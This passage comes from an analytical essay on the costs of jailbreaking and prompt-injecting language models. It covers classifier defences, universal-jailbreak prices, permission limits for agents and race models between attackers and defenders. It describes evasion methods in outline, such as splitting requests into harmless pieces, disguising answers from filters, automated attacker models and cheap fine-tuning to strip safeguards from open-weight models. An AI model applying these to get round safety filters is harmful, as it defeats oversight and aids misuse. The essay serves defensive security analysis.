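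Providers can't fix everything at that speed, so they need to decide what to fix first. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can get it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

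The proposal gives a lower effort score to jailbreaks that require skilled prompting and many retries. That makes sense for human attackers, but an attacker model can automate both, so a jailbreak that is tedious for a person may be more dangerous than its score suggests.

### Layered filters

Filters make each attempt less likely to succeed, so an attacker needs more attempts and leaves more evidence. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which mainly protect against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

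The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two filters. An output filter checked the reply as the model wrote it, and an input filter checked the user's input for attempts to get around the output filter. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a list of what the model may and may not help with.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a public contest with rewards found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

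Further testing exposed a weakness in judging the input and the reply separately. An attacker could break a request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. These tricks also made the answers worse. On a difficult science exam, one lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. An attacker who gets past a filter this way may get poor instructions, although the gap between the two scores suggests that better tricks would harm the answers less.

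The latest version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save computing power, it works in two stages. A linear probe checks every exchange by taking a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

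final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so an input that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. An outsider also can't see the internal numbers the probe uses.

The savings follow from a simple formula. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of all exchanges, then

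average cost per exchange = c₁ + e·c₂

In an earlier two-stage version, the first check was a small language model that used a third as much compute as the second and sent about 10% of exchanges on to it, so the average compute per exchange was 0.43·c₂. The probe uses almost no compute, so the average falls to about 0.055·c₂, roughly an eighth as much. The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

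| Version | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The extra compute required has fallen by a large amount, and the evidence for this is good. According to Anthropic, the latest version adds about 1% to the compute used when it guards Claude Opus 4.

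The refusal rate fell by about a third on a like-for-like basis. Anthropic's announcement reports a fall of 87%, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their comparison. Both intermediate versions refused even less.

The evidence on security is promising but limited. Human testers spent about 1,700 hours on the latest version, and in roughly 198,000 attempts they found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the old design's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average. If the new version were no better and discoveries were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

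The paid testers found no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version without the probe. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The number of hours a filter withstands human testing is therefore a poor guide to how long it would hold against a good attacker model.

Published refusal rates also depend on where the provider sets the threshold. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gets nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters than for any earlier model.

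Later changes give some idea of how much such caution can affect harmless use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after an August update, biology questions went to a less capable model about 85% less often, with the reduction mostly in everyday health and educational questions. Anthropic also says that its newest cybersecurity safeguards cause 60% fewer false alarms, but part of that improvement comes from allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier filters had blocked, rather than from greater accuracy.

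### How long experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how much expert time it took to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. On requests related to biological misuse, experts jailbroke one system in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. The other took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

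The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The time needed to find them hasn't risen steadily either. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and couldn't verify OpenAI's subsequent fix. That test was for cyberattacks, not biology, so the six hours aren't evidence that safeguards had become weaker.

Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that finding a jailbreak takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Providers often design filters for one kind of danger, and these don't block other harmful requests. Protection also varies between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found that the estimated cost of breaking four leading models differed by more than a hundredfold.

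The institute found that general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in data from a public competition (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mostly to how much work companies put into their defences.

These times are useful for comparing systems but can't be converted into running time for an attacker model. A model may try in a minute something that a person would need an hour to think of, but it may also make thousands of attempts at an approach that an expert would drop at once.

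### Why open-weight models are different

Most of these measures need a provider between the user and the model. Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model faces no rate limit, monitoring or bans, and can ignore repairs and disable any filters that came with it. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

A company that offers an open-weight model through its own website can still filter requests and close accounts there. But an attacker can first practise on an exact copy of the model, which removes much of the uncertainty about whether a jailbreak will transfer to the website. The only unfamiliar parts are the company's filters and monitoring.

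Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, could still protect a model after someone downloads it. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence for this but considers it unclear how precise and effective the method can be. Removing the knowledge after training seems less reliable. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that limited further training can often undo the removal.

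Protecting closed models can still give defenders time. The institute cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If only well-protected closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use that period to prepare before it becomes more widely available.

### Limiting what an agent may do

A prompt injection usually does its damage through the agent's tools, so the chance of harm from one attempt is

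P(harm) = P(agent obeys the injection) × P(the system allows the action, given that the agent obeys)

The measures described so far make an attack less likely to fool the model. Limits on permissions reduce the chance of damage even when the attacker has completely fooled the model. Suppose that 20 injections out of 1,000 get an agent to try to email private data. If the agent can send email in only a tenth of its tasks, and the attacks are spread evenly across all its tasks, about two of the 20 do any damage.

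Ordinary software has to enforce limits on an agent's actions, because an injection that can override the user's request can also override a written instruction to be careful. Vendy, the vending-machine agent that GPT-Red attacked, agreed to sell an expensive item for $0.50. A program that rejected any price below cost would have stopped the sale even after the agent agreed to it. Similarly, a program that let customers cancel only their own orders would have prevented the attacker from cancelling someone else's.

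Data theft requires an agent that can read material from outsiders, access private data and send information out. Removing any one of these permissions for a given task prevents the theft. An agent that summarises web pages, for instance, doesn't need to open the user's mailbox.

But an agent with fewer permissions can do less. The system can ask the user to confirm actions that the agent only sometimes needs to take. A clear request to approve a resignation letter would probably have alerted the user in OpenAI's browser example. But people who approve dozens of routine actions a day may stop reading the requests, so confirmation works best for rare and serious actions.

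Permissions do little against a jailbreak meant to extract forbidden information, because the harm lies in the text of the answer. They also can't prevent misuse of an action that the task requires, so an agent that has to reply to email can still send the wrong reply.

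## What an attack costs and what a defence costs

Few safeguards stop an attacker who can make unlimited attempts, so it helps to know how much a defence adds to the attacker's bill. That bill covers building the attacker model, making attempts and replacing closed accounts. Let

- F be the cost of building the attacker model, and S the number of successes it produces before it stops working
- c be the cost of one attempt, and p its chance of success
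- a be the price of an account, and m the number of attempts it lasts

Then

cost per success = F/S + c/p + a/(m·p)

Suppose an attacker model costs $2,000 to train and produces 100 successful jailbreaks. Each attempt costs $0.02, and one in 1,000 succeeds. Each success then costs $40, half for training and half for attempts. If the provider closes an account after every 50 attempts and a new one costs $5, each success also uses up 20 accounts, which adds $100 and brings the total to $140.

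Each kind of defence changes a different part of the formula. The table starts from the $140 example and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Term affected | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Filters cut the success rate to 0.01% | p | $1,220 |
| Identity checks raise the price of an account to $50 | a | $1,040 |
| Monitoring closes accounts after 10 attempts | m | $540 |
| A repair ends the attack after 10 successes | S | $320 |
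| The attacker uses stolen access keys | c and a fall to zero | $20 |

Filters do well here because p affects two of the three terms. The repair adds the least to the attacker's cost, but only because training was cheap. If the attacker had spent $200,000 on training, the same repair would add $18,000 to the cost of each success. Hiding a filter's scores raises F or lowers p, since the attacker has less to learn from. A rate limit mainly slows the attacker down, unless they buy more accounts to get around it. Limits on an agent's permissions lower p if only an actual theft, and not just fooling the agent, counts as a success.

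The account term matters mostly for jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the agent runs on the victim's account, so the provider has no attacker's account to close, except perhaps one the attacker used for practice.

*TRACE* (2026) measures cost per success as the average budget divided by the success rate, and rates a defence by how many times it multiplies that cost. This ratio is convenient for comparing defences, but it leaves out the actual amounts. A defence that raises the cost from 2 cents to 20 cents gets the same rating as one that raises it from $1,000 to $10,000.

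The usual attack success rate hides even more. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, a success counts the same whether it took one query or the whole budget. The paper's alternative gives less credit to successes that needed more steps, but a failure scores zero however many queries it used up. Failures can be most of the bill. In *AIRTBench* (2025), which tested language models on red-teaming challenges, successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06, while failed runs cost between $0.096 and $133.35. When the two differ, c/p becomes

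cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − p)/p

With a 10% success rate, $1 per success and $10 per failure, the attacker pays $91 for each success.

### What attackers' tools have cost

Renting the hardware to train a small attacker model costs tens of dollars. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter attacker against a seven-billion-parameter target in about four hours on four A100 processors. The run would cost about $25 at the $1.59 per processor-hour that Burzyński and colleagues paid. *SEMA* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter attacker in on the order of ten hours on the faster H100. Burzyński and colleagues used larger targets, and their costs included about $35 to rent hardware for a run against Gemma 4 31B and about $31 to generate GPT-OSS-120B's replies during a run.

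These are prices for single runs, and many runs fail. If only one in ten produces a useful attacker, each useful one costs ten times the price of a single run. The figures also leave out the pay of the people who design the training, which could easily exceed the rental cost.

Some automated searches require no training. *AgenticRed* (2026) reports that a five-day search costs $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for hosting models. Two searches in *AutoRISE* (2026) cost $115.85 in total, more than half of it for judges. Testing the resulting attacks on another target cost $1 to $3, so the cost per target falls quickly as the attacker adds targets. *AutoRISE* claims to be about a hundred times cheaper than earlier methods, but its comparison includes training runs from 2023 and 2024 that took hundreds or thousands of processor-hours. The newer runs above are much cheaper.

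Training an attacker against a commercial model costs more. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that training by reward may take 10,000 queries and cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. Its own method cost about $20 in direct charges, plus use of Claude that would have cost about $120 at normal prices but was covered by a subscription. With a flat-rate subscription, the provider may bear part of the cost of developing the attack.

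Single attempts cost very little. *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimated that a five-round attempt against GPT-4o cost 1.85 cents, and called this the cost per jailbreak without dividing by the success rate. The omission makes little difference when most attempts work, as they did on most of the paper's targets, but if only one in 1,000 worked, each success would cost $18.50.

The $2,000 in the example is therefore high for one training run against a small model, but plausible for a project with several failed runs. It would not cover a specialist's salary for long.

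### The price of a reusable jailbreak

The most detailed estimates of what it costs to jailbreak current commercial models come from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks and tested them on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

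In July 2026, the search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their simulated attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about 100. Roughly,

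cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful candidates are all different and grows as they share more techniques. Ten variants of one trick help a searcher less than ten separate tricks, because the searcher may miss all ten variants for the same reason.

By this method, the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. These figures exclude biology, where the random search found nothing on any of the four models. Without the quick first test, the estimates rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini.

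Where the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues give a lower limit of $14,200 on the cost, with 95% confidence. The limit applies only to this kind of search, which leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Attacker models make such attacks, which Timm and colleagues acknowledge can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. The UK AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. The limit is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show which is harder to break.

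The lower prices are uncertain too. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they include only the provider's query charges, not lost accounts or staff time. On the other hand, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes in a sample that people checked, so the search may have produced more successes than the judges counted.

A skilled attacker also needs fewer queries. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini, about 12 and 26 times the rates for random combinations. Timm and colleagues don't estimate what the red-teamer's time would cost an attacker.

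Hagendorff and colleagues call jailbreaking with reasoning models inexpensive. The FAR.AI prices support this for some current products but not all. Where a universal jailbreak exists, reuse lowers the cost per request. If finding one costs $200 and it works on 1,000 requests, the search adds 20 cents to each. The provider can raise that cost by fixing the flaw before the attacker has used it many times.

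### Reading a published failure rate

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and about 3.8% of its indirect ones. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success would be

- 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39% for 1,000 direct attempts
- 1 − (1 − 0.038)^100 ≈ 98% for 100 indirect attempts

The Decoder similarly notes that, at 3.8%, a sizable number would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. But neither result is a forecast for a monitored service.

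The rates are averages over test cases that differ in difficulty. Unless the attacker learns between attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 indirect attempts succeeds is therefore between 3.8% and 98%.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red often had access to the target's output probabilities, an advantage that outsiders lack. They also say the test of indirect injections overstates what real attackers would achieve, because it left out the safeguards around the model. A different attacker may still find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed, as the higher rates on other benchmarks suggest.

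A provider may also stop the attempts. If it closes an account after 50 direct injections, the chance of a success on that account is about 2.5%, not 39%. But an attacker using indirect injection can send one email to 1,000 people. If each of them had an agent read it, a 3.8% success rate would mean about 38 successes. The provider's best defence would be to notice the same text in many places and block it after the first few.

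### What the defender pays

A provider pays some costs once, however many customers it has, and others on every query. Let B be the yearly cost of staff, red-teaming, bounties and safety training, N the number of queries a year, k the extra computing per query, f the rate of false refusals and h the average loss from each one. Then

cost of defence per query = B/N + k + f·h

Suppose a large provider spends $50 million a year on the fixed part of its defence and answers 100 billion queries. Each query costs one cent to answer, and filters add 1% to that, or $10 million a year. If the filters wrongly refuse 0.05% of queries at a loss of $0.50 each, false refusals cost another $25 million. If the provider makes the filters stricter and the rate of false refusals rises to 0.5%, that cost rises to $250 million.

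These amounts are invented, but Anthropic reports the 1% and 0.05% rates for its latest classifiers. The loss from a false refusal is the hardest part to estimate, because most users ask again but a business whose automated process stops may move to a competitor.

The fixed cost can be large. Training GPT-Red alone took far more computing power than any of the attackers priced above. That training also provided protection against many kinds of attack, so comparing its cost with that of one attacker is a little unfair.

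Fixing what the tests find takes staff time. During its work with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI sorted through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI also built special versions of its system for the institute to test.

Bounties bring in more reports, including worthless ones. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that a language model can write a convincing but false security report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. At two hours each, 1,000 false reports would take one person about a working year to review. A provider can use its own models to sort reports, but risks rejecting a real one.

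Filters can also slow the service, because users must wait if the provider checks a complete reply before showing it. If the provider instead shows the text as the model writes it, users may see part of a harmful answer before the filter stops it, as happened in Ntais's test of Llama 3.

### The race to find flaws

A flaw does less harm if the developer finds it before an attacker does. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat this as a race in which each side finds a flaw at a constant average rate, λ_A for the attacker and λ_D for the defender. Then

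P(attacker finds it first) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_D)

If the defender searches four times as fast as the attacker, the attacker finds 20% of the flaws first on average. With 50 independent flaws, that is 10 flaws. The chance that the defender finds all 50 first is 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000. To have an even chance of finding them all first, the defender would have to search about 72 times as fast as the attacker.

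A developer has a useful head start because only it can search for flaws before release. If the defender finds each flaw after three months on average and has three months before release, it finds about 63% of the flaws in that time. With the same speeds as before, the attacker is then first to find 7.4% of the flaws, or about 3.7 of the 50. The attacker still has a 98% chance of finding at least one first.

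However, there is usually more than one attacker. If 20 attackers each search at a quarter of the defender's speed and don't repeat each other's work, then after release they will find 83% of the flaws before the defender does. Outside researchers who report flaws for a bounty add to the defender's search speed.

Flaws in language models often share causes, which makes the defender more likely to win every race but makes each loss worse. Suppose the 50 flaws come from five causes, with ten flaws each, and a good repair removes the cause. There are then five races instead of 50, and the chance that the attacker wins at least one falls from almost 100% to 67%. With a single common cause, it falls to 20%. But with five causes, each race the attacker wins yields ten flaws, and with one cause it yields all 50, so the average number available to the attacker before any repair is still 10 in both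 cases.

General repairs also speed up the defender's work. In an example from Majumdar and Chavan, each round of testing picks one of 50 attacks at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. Repairing all 50 one by one takes an average of 225 rounds. If each repair covers a family of ten attacks, it takes about 11 rounds. In practice, a repair may miss part of a family, and if each has a 50% chance of blocking its whole family, the number of rounds roughly doubles.

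Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing eventually covers every attack in a finite set, provided that testing can always reach the remaining flaws, repairs work and later updates don't undo the repairs. The last condition is hard to guarantee, since further fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training. The set may also grow, because longer inputs and new tools make new attacks possible. The defender can then eventually repair each flaw and still never reach a point where none remain.

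### When an attack stops paying

An attacker who can win the race may still decide that it isn't worth entering. Majumdar and Chavan suppose that the defender chooses its defences first, and the attacker sees them and decides how hard to search. Let v be what a working attack earns per day, g the cost of each unit of the attacker's search speed, and μ the rate at which the defender repairs a flaw after a breach. The attacker gives up when

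λ_D × μ ≥ v / g

Otherwise, the chance of a breach is 1 − √(λ_D · μ · g / v).

Suppose an attack earns $400 a day and searching at an average rate of one flaw a day costs $100, so v/g is 4. If the defender's search and repair rates are also one a day, the chance of a breach is 50%. Doubling the repair rate lowers it to 29%, because a breach that ends sooner earns less. If the defender doubles its search rate as well, the attacker can no longer profit from searching.

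Stronger defence can at first lead to more attacking. In the same example, with a repair rate of one a day, raising the defender's search rate from 0.25 to 1 makes the attacker raise its own from 0.75 to 1. The chance of a breach still falls, from 75% to 50%. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of AI in cybersecurity, describes a related effect, in which investment in defence can encourage attackers to invest too because they have more defences to wear down.

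A defender may also find full deterrence too expensive. With the repair rate fixed, it is worth paying for only if one more unit of search speed costs at most L·g/(2v), where L is the defender's own loss per day of breach. In the example, a company that loses $1,000 a day should pay up to $125 per unit. If it bears only $200 of that loss and its customers or the public bear the rest, the limit falls to $25, so a company that considers only its own losses may spend too little.

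The model fits attacks that earn money for as long as they work, such as selling access to a jailbroken product. It fits theft less well, because someone who has copied a mailbox or obtained dangerous instructions has already gained most of the value, and a quick repair takes little away from them. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defences are and base their decisions on profit.

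### Which side automation favours

The case for attacker models starts from the fact that an attacker needs only one flaw, which it can reuse, while a developer has to find nearly all of them. An attacker can also fail thousands of times, whereas the developer has to keep the service useful to everyone else while defending it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, which makes it worthwhile to attack small or unusual systems that were not worth a skilled person's time.

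The developer may have the advantage because it can use the same tools as an attacker, with more money and better access. It can search for attacks before release, see why an attack failed, and protect every user of a hosted model with one repair. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections as the company's best model of four months earlier. An attacker using those attacks would have to spend six times as much on attempts for each success.

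A calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a product has 50 flaws, and the attacker and the developer each independently find any given flaw with probability x. The developer repairs every flaw it finds. The probability that the attacker finds at least one flaw the developer missed is then 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^50.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
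|---|---|
| 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 5% |

When both sides get better tools, the attacker benefits at first, and the developer benefits only once it has found nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe examined this effect of rising investment in 2019, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses their work to discuss AI in cybersecurity. Each new model or tool may introduce new flaws and shift the advantage back towards the attacker.

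Research on language models gives little reason to think developers are near the bottom row. The UK AI Security Institute keeps finding universal jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks defeated all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. But the published record may exaggerate the attacker's advantage. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack paper succeeds if its attack breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while researchers expect a defence to work across many models and attacks.

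Direct contests might settle the question better, but few exist. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) entered AI agents in competitions in which teams attack each other's computers and defend their own. It found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence when a successful defence also had to keep the service running. The paper calls this near-parity, but a small experiment can miss a real difference. The agents attacked ordinary computer services rather than a language model's safeguards.

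The FAR.AI prices suggest that, for large developers of hosted models, effort matters more than any built-in advantage. The whole random search on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700 ($58 for each of 63 jailbreaks). Any large developer could afford to run it before release, and two of the four models resisted every combination. Automation has probably helped these developers against cheap, widely known attacks. Attackers who are experts or who have a well-trained attacker model still seem to have the advantage, although they now have to spend more.

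### Small companies and open-weight models

A small company that builds on someone else's model is in a weaker position. If it pays one employee $100,000 a year to handle security and serves a million queries in that year, that adds 10 cents to each query, 200 times the fixed cost in the large provider's example. The company benefits from the provider's fixes to the model, but it has to find the flaws in its own instructions, tools and permissions.

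Automation makes testing cheaper for such a company. If trying existing attacks on another target costs $1 to $3, as in *AutoRISE*, even a very small firm can afford it. Fixing the weaknesses that testing finds is harder, because the firm usually can't retrain the model. Its most reliable option is to limit what the agent may do, which needs ordinary programming and no large budget. A firm that does nothing is still exposed to attackers who automate their search.

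For open-weight models, the attacker pays only for computing. Repairs don't reach downloaded copies, so μ in the deterrence formula is close to zero, and no realistic amount of testing after release will deter the attacker.

Attackers often don't need jailbreaks. *Token Buncher* (2025) put the computation needed to fine-tune an open-weight model to follow harmful requests at 1.00 to 1.83 processor-hours, compared with 500 to 2,560 to teach a base model to follow instructions, including harmful ones. At a few dollars per processor-hour, removing the safeguards costs less than $10, so spending even $100 on an attacker model to get past them would make little sense.

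The developer therefore has to use its advantage in computing power before release. Safeguards on a hosted copy still protect the people whose data the service handles, but they don't stop someone who wants only the model's knowledge, because that person can run the model elsewhere.
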